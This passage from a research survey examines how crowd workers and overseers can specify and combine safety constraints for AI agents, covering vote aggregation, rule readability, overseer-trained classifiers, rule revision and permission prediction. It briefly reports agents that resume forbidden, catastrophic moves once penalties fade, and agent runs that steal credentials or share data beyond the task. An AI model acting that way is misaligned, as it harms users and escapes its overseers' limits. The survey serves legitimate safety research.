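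Rules that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *SAFECHAIN* (2019), a study of attacks on smart homes through chains of rules, reports a survey with 79 valid responses. Participants found rules that could form such chains less appealing than ordinary ones, but several people sharing a home were still likely to adopt all the rules needed for a chain between them. Crowd workers who each write a rule for one action could create a similar problem, because none of them sees the whole constraint. One worker might let an agent read a customer's file and another might let it send e-mails, without either considering an agent that does both.

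Workers could also check finished rules instead of writing them. Mandel and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhuo in which people judged ready-made constraints for simulated planning tasks. But in an experiment with formal rules, people were poor at checking them and tended to approve bad ones, even though checking a rule might seem easier than writing one.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could interpret rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how something may behave over time. In this notation, G[0,10](distance > 2) means that the distance must stay above 2 throughout the first ten units of time, and F[0,10](distance > 2) means that it must exceed 2 at least once in that time. The 62 participants saw capture-the-flag game boards, each with a rule for the blue team. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some such plans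 could lose, or no plan could satisfy the rule.

Participants got 45% of the answers right, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. More often than not, they judged valid rules correctly but misjudged rules that left room for blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This error is especially bad for a constraint, because the reviewer approves a rule after seeing it work in one case.

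Replacing the symbols with indented English text or decision trees did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. So workers and experts may not understand everything a rule in Riddle Books permits, even though the sentences are readable.

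The Riddle Books task is easier in one important respect, because each rule describes a single diagram and the reader doesn't have to imagine every way a game could go. The 45% figure is probably too pessimistic for this task. The comparison is closer for an agent that takes many steps.

Siu and colleagues propose showing people examples of behaviour alongside a rule, which the "Show Examples" button already does in a simple form. They also suggest asking which of several rules is valid, so that people can't simply approve the only rule offered. They tested neither idea in their experiment. Harmful permissions can occur only among the states a rule includes, so for a constraint it would make sense to show more included examples than excluded ones, and to favour unusual diagrams.

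### Rules in plain English

Workers would not need menus or predicates if they could write rules in their own words. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) collected such rules on Mechanical Turk and trained an agent to obey them. Their test environment, HazardWorld, includes a grid on which the agent collects balls, boxes and keys while avoiding lava, water or grass. It also includes a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot.

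Some of the rules set a budget, such as stepping on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance from an object. The rest depended on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The Riddle Books menus couldn't express that last rule unless the state included where the agent had already been.

Yang and colleagues gave each worker a picture, the object to avoid and the relevant number or earlier event, and the worker put this into words for another person. HazardWorld therefore tests whether people can phrase a given rule and whether an agent can follow it, but not whether crowd workers can work out the right rule themselves.

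Even for this simple job, a student had to remove answers that were off-topic or did not make clear what to avoid, such as "good" and "asdf". The collection cost about $1,500, or roughly 45 cents per usable rule. Some of the remaining rules were still ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether the rule not to touch the water "or water will become risky" forbids the first touch or only advises against it.

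The agent has two parts. An interpreter reads the rule, looks at the squares around the agent and marks those that contain something forbidden. It also estimates the limit h, the number of violations that the rule allows, and for rules about earlier events it keeps track of where the agent has been. A second network uses these outputs to choose a move. Writing π for the agent's way of choosing moves, the aim is to

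maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h,

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost of violations. Because both are averages, an agent can meet the condition and still exceed the limit in some games. Yang and colleagues leave stricter guarantees to future work.

They trained the agent on 80% of the rules and tested it on the rest, with new maps or goals. On the grid, for example, the key changed from the most valuable object to one that lowered the agent's score. Their method earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. It could also follow several rules at once without retraining, by combining the squares it marked for each rule. Yang and colleagues say that HazardWorld remains far from solved, particularly for complex rules and tasks that need planning or memory.

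The test rules had new wording but were of types the agent had already seen, so the results don't show that it could follow a new type of rule. The interpreter also learned from random exploration, with software recording every violation. This is harmless in a simulator, but a tutor trained the same way would have to show children bad hints unless people labelled enough examples beforehand.

Large language models can now apply a plain-language rule without such training. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues compared this with the older methods. Each of 37 people without programming experience labelled 100 YouTube comments as a personal standard. They then spent up to 15 minutes building a filter for unwanted comments in each of three ways: labelling examples, writing rules, and writing a prompt that told a language model what to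 remove.

Prompts generally produced better filters more quickly, mainly because they caught a larger share of the unwanted comments. For all three methods, a similar share of the removed comments were actually unwanted. Removing a comment corresponds to forbidding an action, so an unwanted comment left up is equivalent to a false positive here, which is the more serious error for a constraint.

But the filters were hard to refine, and those built with prompts often stopped improving within five minutes. Some participants then added misclassified comments to their prompts as examples or made the prompts more like lists of rules. Participants found labelling easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it, and written rules easiest for blocking specific topics or events. Wang and colleagues conclude that tools should offer several methods. However, each filter only had to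 match its creator's own taste, while a constraint for a public tutor has to be right for children its author doesn't know.

Research on turning plain-language rules into checks on agents has continued, but little of it tests whether ordinary people can state the right rule. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, describe how to translate a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a violation score that a language agent must keep below a limit. Their system, tested in a small text-based navigation game, infers its constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, so users don't write them. *Options, Not Clicks* came closer to testing whether people can state the right rule, because its participants wrote the constraints themselves.

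*ReasonSTL* (2026) and *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) work on translating ordinary language into signal temporal logic. A program can test an agent's recorded behaviour exactly against a formula in this logic, which it can't do with an English sentence. But it is hard to find out whether the formula means what the user meant. Given the results of Siu and colleagues, it would be unwise to rely on users' approval of the formula, or even of an English version of it. A project could instead show users several actions that the translated rule would allow and ask whether any should be forbidden.

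## Combining many workers' answers into one constraint

Better screening and interfaces improve each worker's answers, but an agent needs a single function Ĉ that gives one answer for every state-action pair. Mandel and colleagues never built one, but at the end of the 2020 paper they suggest two ideas that they did not test: taking a majority vote among the workers who judged a pair, and denying by default, which means setting Ĉ(s, a) = false for any pair that nobody judged.

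Taken literally, the proposal would permit a pair after a single "yes" if nobody else had judged it. In Riddle Books, most judged pairs would have had only one verdict. The 117 HITs for single verdicts in the fourth experiment contained at most 585 questions about new pairs. If all 54,000 pairs were equally likely to come up, only about three would have been judged more than once. A majority vote would have changed almost nothing, and precision would have stayed near 24%. A project therefore has to send the same pair to several workers on purpose. It should also forbid pairs that end in a tie or have too few votes.

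### How many "yes" votes to require

Suppose that 20% of pairs are safe, and that each worker says "safe" to 70% of the safe pairs and 20% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, one worker says "safe" to 140 of the 200 safe pairs and 160 of the 800 harmful ones. A single worker's "safe" answer is then right 140 times out of 300, or 47% of the time.

If three workers make their mistakes independently, all of them approve a given safe pair with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and a given harmful pair with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Requiring three "yes" votes therefore permits about 69 safe pairs and 6 harmful ones, for a precision of 91%. A majority needs only two:

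- safe pairs permitted: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784
- harmful pairs permitted: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

This comes to 157 safe pairs and 83 harmful ones, or 65% precision. The table adds the results for five workers.

| "Yes" votes required | Recall | Harmful pairs permitted | Precision | Answers needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 70% | 20% | 47% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 78% | 10.4% | 65% | 2.3 |
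| 3 of 3 | 34% | 0.8% | 91% | 1.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 5.8% | 78% | 3.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.7% | 95% | 2.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 99% | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that the software asks workers one at a time and stops once the result is certain. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a single "no" decides the result, and most pairs get one right away. If one answer on every pair costs about $10,000, this rule would cost roughly $14,000, compared with $30,000 for asking three people about every pair. The 4-of-5 rule would cost about $28,000 and has higher precision and recall than the 3-of-3 rule, because one mistaken "no" doesn't rule out a good hint.

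One way to compare these rules is to calculate how likely a pair that only just passes is to be safe. The odds that a random pair is safe are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Two "yes" votes and one "no" give odds of 0.25 × 3.5² × 0.375 = 1.15, or a 53% chance of being safe. A majority of three accepts these split pairs along with unanimous ones, 91% of which are safe.

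If permitting a harmful action does L times as much damage as permitting a safe one does good, the agent should have permission only when the chance that the action is safe is above L ÷ (L + 1). The CarefulCar bonus had L = 5, so its break-even point was 83%. Three "yes" votes out of three are enough to exceed that, and so are four out of five, which give a 93% chance of safety. Three out of five are not enough, because they give only a 60% chance. With L = 50, the break-even point is 98%, and only five out of five are enough.

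The same reasoning supports denying by default, because an unjudged pair has a 20% chance of being safe, well below either break-even point. The conclusion reverses for the hospital agent that decides when to call a nurse. If wrongly forbidding a call does 20 times as much damage as wrongly permitting one, L is 1/20 and the break-even point is about 5%. The agent should then be allowed to call even if only one of three workers says "yes", which gives an 11% chance that the call is safe. It should also be allowed to call in situations nobody has judged, where the chance is 20%.

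The 70% and 20% are invented, and a real project would need an expert to label a random sample of pairs to measure them. Screening questions would make workers look better than they are, because the known safe diagram is the one the educator had in mind and is probably easier to recognise than other good matches, and the fake message about finishing the HIT is much easier to reject than an ordinary bad hint.

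### When workers make the same mistake

The gain from voting depends on workers making different mistakes, but some harmful pairs fool most workers. For example, a hint about adding the apples to the grapes fits the story, so workers who skim the diagram may all miss that the child has already drawn the total.

Suppose that one in six harmful pairs looks safe to 70% of workers, and that each of the other harmful pairs looks safe to only 10%. Workers still approve 20% of harmful pairs on average, so a single "yes" is right 47% of the time, as before. But requiring a "yes" from a majority of three workers now gives 56% precision instead of 65%, and requiring it from all three gives 60% instead of 91%. The misleading pairs attract as many "yes" votes as the safe ones, so no vote count can tell them apart. Since 1,000 pairs include 200 safe ones and 133 misleading ones, adding workers can't raise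 precision above 60%.

Workers can also share a misunderstanding of the task itself. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some consistently marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well.

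Fake gold would not catch workers who check hints only against the story. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions and add a gold question that exposes the mistake, such as one with a hint that fits the story but not the diagram. To find such mistakes, someone has to read a sample of the pairs that workers approved unanimously, because a review of only split votes will miss them.

### Giving reliable workers more weight

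A plain vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is without knowing the correct answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people for boredom and engagement, describes it as a loop. For safe and harmful pairs, the loop works like this:

1. Take the majority answer for each pair as a first guess at the truth.
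2. Compare each worker's answers with these guesses to estimate r, the share of safe pairs the worker approves, and f, the share of harmful pairs.
3. Recalculate the odds that each pair is safe, multiplying by r ÷ f for every worker who said "yes" and by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f) for every worker who said "no".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The method also estimates what share of all pairs is safe, as *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) explains. Step 3 uses that share to set the starting odds.

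Suppose a careful worker approves 70% of safe pairs and 5% of harmful ones, while two careless workers each approve 90% of safe pairs and 80% of harmful ones. A "yes" from the careful worker multiplies the odds that a pair is safe by 14, and a "yes" from a careless worker multiplies them by only 1.125. If the careful worker rejects a pair and the other two approve it, a majority vote permits it. With prior odds of 0.25, the weighted odds are 0.25 × 0.316 × 1.125² = 0.1, or a 9% chance that the pair is safe, so a constraint based on them forbids it.

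These weights need more data than Riddle Books collected. With two gold questions in every HIT and a limit of five HITs, a worker would judge at most 24 new pairs, perhaps five of them safe. Five answers are too few to tell a worker who approves 70% of safe pairs from one who approves 40%. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two language models' labels, starting from 400 human labels. A constraint project could also start from expert labels, and could let workers who pass the screens do more HITs.

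The method also doesn't protect against shared mistakes. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out that the method assumes workers err independently and that each worker's error rates are the same for every item. Misleading hints violate both assumptions. If most workers fall for them, the first guess in step 1 is wrong, and the few who noticed the problem look unreliable in step 2. Each further round can give the people who were right even less weight. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that the method's error rate can become exponentially small, but also identifies pitfalls in comparing it with majority voting.

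A worker who judges harm by different values from the majority looks unreliable because their answers differ from most others. Reliability weights are therefore appropriate only for questions that have a correct answer.

### Telling mistakes from differences in values

Oesterling and colleagues identify a third cause of disagreement besides mistakes and differences in values: ambiguous instructions, which someone has to clarify. For example, the instructions in their data did not specify whether a chatbot that changes the subject has dealt adequately with a harmful remark, and raters disagreed about it. Ambiguity and differences in values often overlap, since clarifying an instruction can mean choosing between values.

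To find the causes, Oesterling and colleagues used software to mark which of many concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a refusal. They then fitted a short set of rules to each person's ratings, in the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C", and compared it with rules fitted to experts' ratings. This showed that some raters were judging the user. The rules are approximations, and in tests on labels from language models they reproduced between 71% and 83% of the answers. Each person's rules were also fitted to up to 350 ratings, far more than a Riddle Books worker provides.

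A simpler check is to show workers a few of the same pairs again a week later. Workers who change their answers were probably guessing. Those who repeat them either have a settled view or misunderstood something the same way both times, and asking for their reasons would usually show which.

Workers' demographic groups explain little of their disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight sets of safety ratings of text and images. Knowing raters' cultural region reduced the unexplained variation between them by about 5% on average, as did knowing their age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also found only a weak link between demographics and ratings in a safety dataset with 123 ratings per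 item, even though agreement was low (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rest of the disagreement could come from carelessness, personal values or different readings of the question.

Small average differences can still matter for particular items. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people from 30 demographic groups rated 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The researchers then simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing a panel of five ratings from one group and a second panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed. The collection favoured images on which trained reviewers had already disagreed.

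### Majority, veto or separate constraints

A majority vote suits cases where everyone has a similar stake, because it counts each person equally and stops a few people from blocking an action that most consider harmless. But if a harm falls mainly on one group, the majority can overrule that group every time. Suppose an advertisement distresses 15% of people, who would all reject it, while everyone else would approve it. A random panel of three would permit it 94% of the time by majority vote. Even if all three must approve, it would pass 61% of the time, because that is how often the panel would include nobody from the group. A random panel needs 19 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group, so it is much cheaper to recruit members deliberately.

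Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often a pooled vote would hide one group's objection. They sorted countries into four groups by whether people's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that most people in exactly one group would call it unsafe. One example was an online comment attacking the Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression group found it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression group did. If every rate of objection is assumed equally likely before seeing the ratings, the chance that most of the first group would object is 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98%, and for the second group it is 0.5⁹ = 0.2%.

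In most of the datasets, 11% to 14% of items were sensitive in this sense. The overall share fell to about 3% when Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 70%, which suggests that many cases were close. With three raters in each of four groups, an item can count as sensitive when two raters in one group vote "unsafe" and nobody else does, so one changed vote would reverse the result. The figure of about 10% is therefore an uncertain estimate of what a majority vote would miss, and it comes from offensive text and images rather than agents' actions.

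A veto lets any affected group forbid an action. The case for a veto is strong when the harm to the group is serious and the agent has plenty of alternatives, as an advertising system does. Oesterling and colleagues similarly propose supplementing the majority's rules with those used by under-represented groups. These rules can only mark items unsafe, so adding more never removes a prohibition.

Giving each group a veto blocks more safe actions as the number of groups grows. If each group independently rejects 5% of safe actions by mistake, four groups together permit 81% of them, but 30 groups permit only 21%. A project should require a majority within each group so that one careless person can't cast its veto. Someone also has to decide which groups are affected, which is as contested as deciding whom to recruit. The comment about the Church shows why this matters, since a veto for everyone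 who finds it offensive would also prevent an agent from repeating criticism of a powerful institution.

Some research on training chatbots preserves raters' disagreements instead of reducing them to a single answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. People who rated the same response differed in 85% of cases, counting even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Training models on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on the majority's ratings, but it also used about three times as many ratings, which may explain part of the difference. A constraint has to give a yes-or-no answer, so it can't preserve disagreement in this way. But a project that stores every vote can change its threshold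 later, or apply different thresholds for different users, without collecting new votes.

If each user has a separate constraint, nobody is outvoted. This suits decisions that affect only the user, such as which personal data an agent may pass to a booking service. The difficulty is getting enough answers from each person. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data they would let an agent share, then predicted each person's other choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, with a precision of 92.8%. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the user's own answers, and answers about one to four requests improved it substantially.

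People also make mistakes about their own preferences. Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little, and when a constraint is built from one person's answers, no other votes can correct these mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares users' standing rules with approval of each action. Because a user's wishes can also conflict with other limits, it judges decisions both by whether the assigned task required the action and by whether the user wanted the agent to take it without asking.

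The options can work together. A shared constraint, set by a vote or with vetoes, can forbid actions that harm other people, and each user can then add prohibitions but not remove any:

Ĉ(s, a) = Ĉ_shared(s, a) AND Ĉ_user(s, a).

For a tutor, a school or a parent would have to set the second part, since the child is the one who needs protecting.

### Merging rules

When several workers write a rule for the same action, the software can merge the rules without comparing their wording. It counts how many rules include a given state. A union permits the action in that state if any rule includes it, an intersection if every rule does, and a majority vote if more than half do.

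If each rule behaved like a worker in the earlier example, with independent mistakes, the union of three rules would have 33% precision and 97% recall. The intersection would have 91% precision and 34% recall, and the majority vote would have 65% precision and 78% recall. In practice, mistakes in rules cluster, and the best method depends on what the writers tend to forget.

Suppose a hint about drawing the total suits only diagrams with both blocks and no bracket. One worker requires both blocks but forgets the bracket, and another excludes brackets but forgets the blocks. The intersection of their rules is correct, while the union also permits the hint in many diagrams where it is wrong. The car, however, may use a wet road with tyres that grip in the wet, or a snowy road with studded tyres. If one worker thinks only of rain and another only of snow, the union of their rules is correct.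 The intersection permits almost nothing, because it requires the road to be wet and snowy and the car to have both kinds of tyre.

A rule is too permissive if the worker forgot a condition, and too strict if they forgot a case. Riddle Books' rules were only 41% precise, so missing conditions were probably the bigger problem. The intersection of the workers' rules would therefore be the safer starting point. It would never be empty, because every rule that passes screening includes the educator's original diagram. If the project keeps "no states" answers as requests for single verdicts, it should leave them out of the merge, because even one would forbid the hint everywhere.

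If one worker carelessly submits a rule that covers all states, the union of the workers' rules also covers all states and is useless as a constraint, but the intersection is unaffected. In a majority vote among three rules, a state then needs to match only one of the other two. No merging method can add a condition that the menus don't offer, such as the exact position of a bar.

A project could make up for what the menus lack by asking workers for single verdicts on every pair the rules permit. In the fourth experiment, the rules permitted 1,246 pairs, of which an estimated 511 were safe and 735 harmful. If the project kept only the pairs that two more workers both approved, and those workers were as accurate as in the example, about 250 safe pairs and 29 harmful ones would remain. This would raise precision from 41% to 89%, and the extra answers would cost about $330. The real result would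 probably be worse, because workers are more likely to wrongly approve a bad hint that another worker's rule already permitted than a random bad hint.

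## Extending the crowd's judgements to situations nobody has judged

A project has votes only on the state-action pairs it asked workers about. It can deny all other pairs by default, but how much this limits the agent depends on how often states recur. Children in Riddle Books keep getting stuck on the same 540 diagrams, so the tutor can reuse each judgement. A language-model agent hardly ever meets the same state twice, because its state includes the conversation so far. If it could act only where someone had already judged the exact pair, it could do almost nothing.

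The alternative is to predict the missing judgements from the ones the project has, but a wrong guess could permit harm. The break-even points for votes apply to predictions too. To justify permitting an action, the chance that it is safe must exceed 83% if permitting a harmful action does five times as much damage as permitting a safe one does good (L = 5), and 98% if L = 50. But a predictor may give a probability of 98% in a situation unlike any in its training data, where the figure means very little.

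### Training a classifier on a person's interventions

Saunders and colleagues tried predicting an overseer's judgements in 2017, in Atari experiments where two of them acted as overseers. For about four hours, the overseer saw every frame of a slowed-down game and the move the agent proposed. If the move was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each state-action pair and whether the overseer had blocked it.

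The researchers then trained an image classifier on these records, and it replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. To avoid missing catastrophes, they could start with a very strict threshold, which also blocked many harmless moves, and relax it until the agent could learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. With the classifier, they caused none in Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where the agent had to avoid shooting its own barriers. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. Catastrophes take more forms in Road Runner than in Pong, and the classifier failed on cases unlike its training data.

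Labelling mistakes also made classifiers less reliable. With an earlier version of the Road Runner classifier, the agent died at a rate of 0.002 per frame. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, the rate fell to 0.0001. Those labels came from researchers who had designed the task. In some versions of the Riddle Books task, by contrast, about three quarters of the crowd workers' approvals were wrong, and a classifier trained on them would learn to approve bad hints.

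Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could replace the classifier. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them never stopped completely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer experiences the penalty, and as it keeps learning, it gradually starts trying the zone again. Even the agent under the classifier's control attempted a catastrophe about once in a hundred games, so a constraint has to stay in force after the agent appears to have learned it.

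The method's main cost is the overseer's time:

watching time = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was so low because an untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that already behaved well, the researchers would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples. That is about 110 days of nonstop watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days, to teach one very simple rule. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year, because an agent in that game might need 100 million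 frames to find every ledge it could fall off.

So the better an agent behaves, the longer people must watch it to learn from its mistakes. A crowd project can avoid most of the wait by choosing what workers see. If four out of five random pairs in Riddle Books are harmful, ρ is only 1.25. At about 47 seconds per question, collecting 120 harmful examples would take roughly two hours. A classifier for a hundred different hints would need many more examples, but the workers would spend their time reading hints rather than waiting for something to go wrong.

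Where harmful actions are rare, a project could take cases from incident reports or ask someone to construct them. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on. They also suggest recording why an action was catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the classifier might need fewer of them. Riddle Books' explanations cover only "yes" answers, so a project that wanted reasons for training would have to ask for them after "no" too, and would lose the advantage of making refusal the easy answer.

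The 2017 experiments used only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses mistakes that lead to catastrophe several steps later by giving the system a learned model of its environment. The overseer only has to label states as dangerous or not. Before each move, the system simulates several further steps, and four classifiers estimate the danger at each one. If their average estimate exceeds a threshold at any step, the system blocks the move and plans a safer one. Xu and colleagues report that this method had fewer catastrophes in five simulated control tasks than the methods they compared it with, including the 2017 one. It depends on the learned model correctly predicting where actions lead.

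### Revising readable rules

With an image classifier, an overseer can read and correct only the training labels. *AutoSpec*, by Ma and colleagues, instead uses rules to extend people's judgements. Software starts with rules that experts have written for an agent and revises them as people mark each of the agent's runs (the sequence of actions in one session) as safe or unsafe. Marking runs is easier than judging pairs because people don't have to identify the action that caused the trouble, but any harm has already happened by the time they mark a run.

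The rules combine predicates, much as the Riddle Books menus do, except that they describe what to forbid. For example, a rule might forbid a command if it is destructive AND its target is not a temporary file. The software has between 16 and 24 predicates to work with, depending on the type of agent. It repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current rules to the marked runs and collect the mistakes, which are unsafe runs that no rule caught and safe runs that a rule flagged.
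2. Search for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed unsafe runs and false of the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. Use these predicates to propose edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a new rule.
4. Test the proposals on all the marked runs and keep the best one if it improves on the current rules. Otherwise, stop.

The search in step 2 uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. Suppose the original rule forbids every network call. It flags many harmless scripts that download software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, because the script reaches the network by an unusual route. The system then adds a second rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside host.

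Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of an agent that executes code and 100 runs of a simulated household robot, about half of them unsafe. Their main score is F1, which combines u, the share of unsafe runs the rules caught, with v, the share of alarms that were justified:

F1 = 2uv ÷ (u + v).

| Method | Code | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' original rules | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Random edits to the rules | 0.69 | 0.49 |
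| Edits without the logic search | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Language model shown ten marked runs | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| *AutoSpec* | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The experts' rules were too strict for code and too lenient for the robot. They caught 37 of 38 unsafe code runs but also flagged 31 safe ones. For the robot, they flagged no safe runs but missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones.

The scores in the last row are probably too high. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on runs that the system had not learned from, but both are identical to its scores on the runs it did learn from. The robot results also cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data. In a separate test, the system learned from 70% of the runs and scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot on the other 30%, which were new tasks. The robot score is lower than the language model's 0.88, although the two come from different sets of runs.

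The code test may also have been too easy. Ma and colleagues told a language model to write safe runs that resembled the unsafe ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. In real use, harmless work will often trigger those predicates.

On the new tasks, the revised rules missed about 8% of the unsafe code runs and 11% of the unsafe robot runs. If these tasks had the same mix of safe and unsafe runs as the full data, about 93% of the code runs and 86% of the robot runs that the rules allowed were safe. Both figures are above the break-even point for L = 5 but below the one for L = 50, and L = 50 is closer to the damage done by deleting somebody's files.

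The rules list only what is forbidden, so the agent may do anything they don't mention, including dangerous things nobody foresaw. A crowd project could instead use the same search to learn what is permitted. It would start from a rule that permits an action in no states, widen the rule when people mark the action safe, and add conditions when the rule permits something harmful. Unforeseen cases would then stay forbidden. Ma and colleagues did not test this version.

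The rules' main advantage is that people can correct them. Ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, rated the rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 3.45 for a language model's explanations. The gap was wider for ease of improving the system, with scores of 4.83 and 2.73. One practitioner doubted that changing a few words of a prompt would fix one mistake without causing another. These were specialists, however, and Siu and colleagues' experiment showed that people can find a rule readable and still misjudge what it allows.

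Mistakes that no edit can fix are also useful because they show that the available predicates can't separate some safe runs from unsafe ones. A "no states" answer in Riddle Books can show a similar limitation.

### Predicting a user's choices from similar users

In November 2025, Wu and colleagues built a permission predictor that extends the judgements of one person at a time. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered questions such as whether a travel tool could have their passport details. They could choose to always share the data, never share it, or allow or refuse it just once and have the assistant ask again next time. The predictor uses only the 7,563 "always" and "never" answers, which came from 181 people.

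It has two parts. The first is collaborative filtering, the method that film services use to recommend what similar viewers liked. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each type of request, in which most cells are empty. The system gives every user and every request a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists until

score = (user's list) · (request's list)

is high where the user allowed the request and low where they refused. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Users who answer alike end up with similar lists, so the system can fill a gap in one user's row from what the others did. It has nothing to go on for a type of data that nobody has been asked about.

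The second part, a language model, can handle new types of data. It predicts a user's next decision, with a confidence level, from a description of their past decisions, age group, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. In the combined version, it also receives the collaborative filter's confident predictions as further examples. Including all the predictions made the results worse.

Combining collaborative filtering with the language model gave an accuracy of 85.1%, only slightly better than collaborative filtering alone (83.3%) or the language model alone (84.4%). Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. The predictor was less accurate than that (66.9%) when it had none of a user's decisions, but it reached 77.7% with the user's decisions from one to four queries.

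The combined predictor would have shared data in about 350 (15%) of the 2,319 cases where the user had refused. At its precision of 92.8%, relying on it does more good than harm only if L, the harm of sharing something against a user's wishes relative to the benefit of sharing something they wanted shared, is below about 13. That might be true for film preferences, but it is unlikely to be true for bank details.

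Wu and colleagues can raise accuracy to 94.4% by acting only on predictions with at least 0.91 confidence. These cover 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under its own strict threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

The predictor was also most accurate where mistakes matter least. It was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, but only 71% of the time about driving licence numbers and 59% about payment details. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals, which only briefly annoy the user. But it would have overridden more than a quarter of people's refusals to share employment details and travel history.

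Accuracy also varied between people, which the averages don't show. It was 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users, 69.7% for the least predictable fifth, and 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

A correct prediction may still be unsafe, because "correct" here means matching what the user chose. Nine out of ten participants shared data the task didn't need in at least 15% of the requests they saw. A predictor trained on their choices will overshare in the same way. The test also leaves out the requests on which people wanted to be asked again. Participants gave a permanent answer to only about 45% of requests on average, so the predictor's accuracy on the rest is unknown.

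### Finding what people with different goals all avoid

Users who want different things from an agent may still object to the same dangers. One passenger wants a taxi to hurry and another wants a smooth ride, but neither wants it to hit a cyclist. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to infer these shared objections from people's choices between pairs of paths, without asking anyone about safety.

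They write the reward behind a person's choices as

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a),

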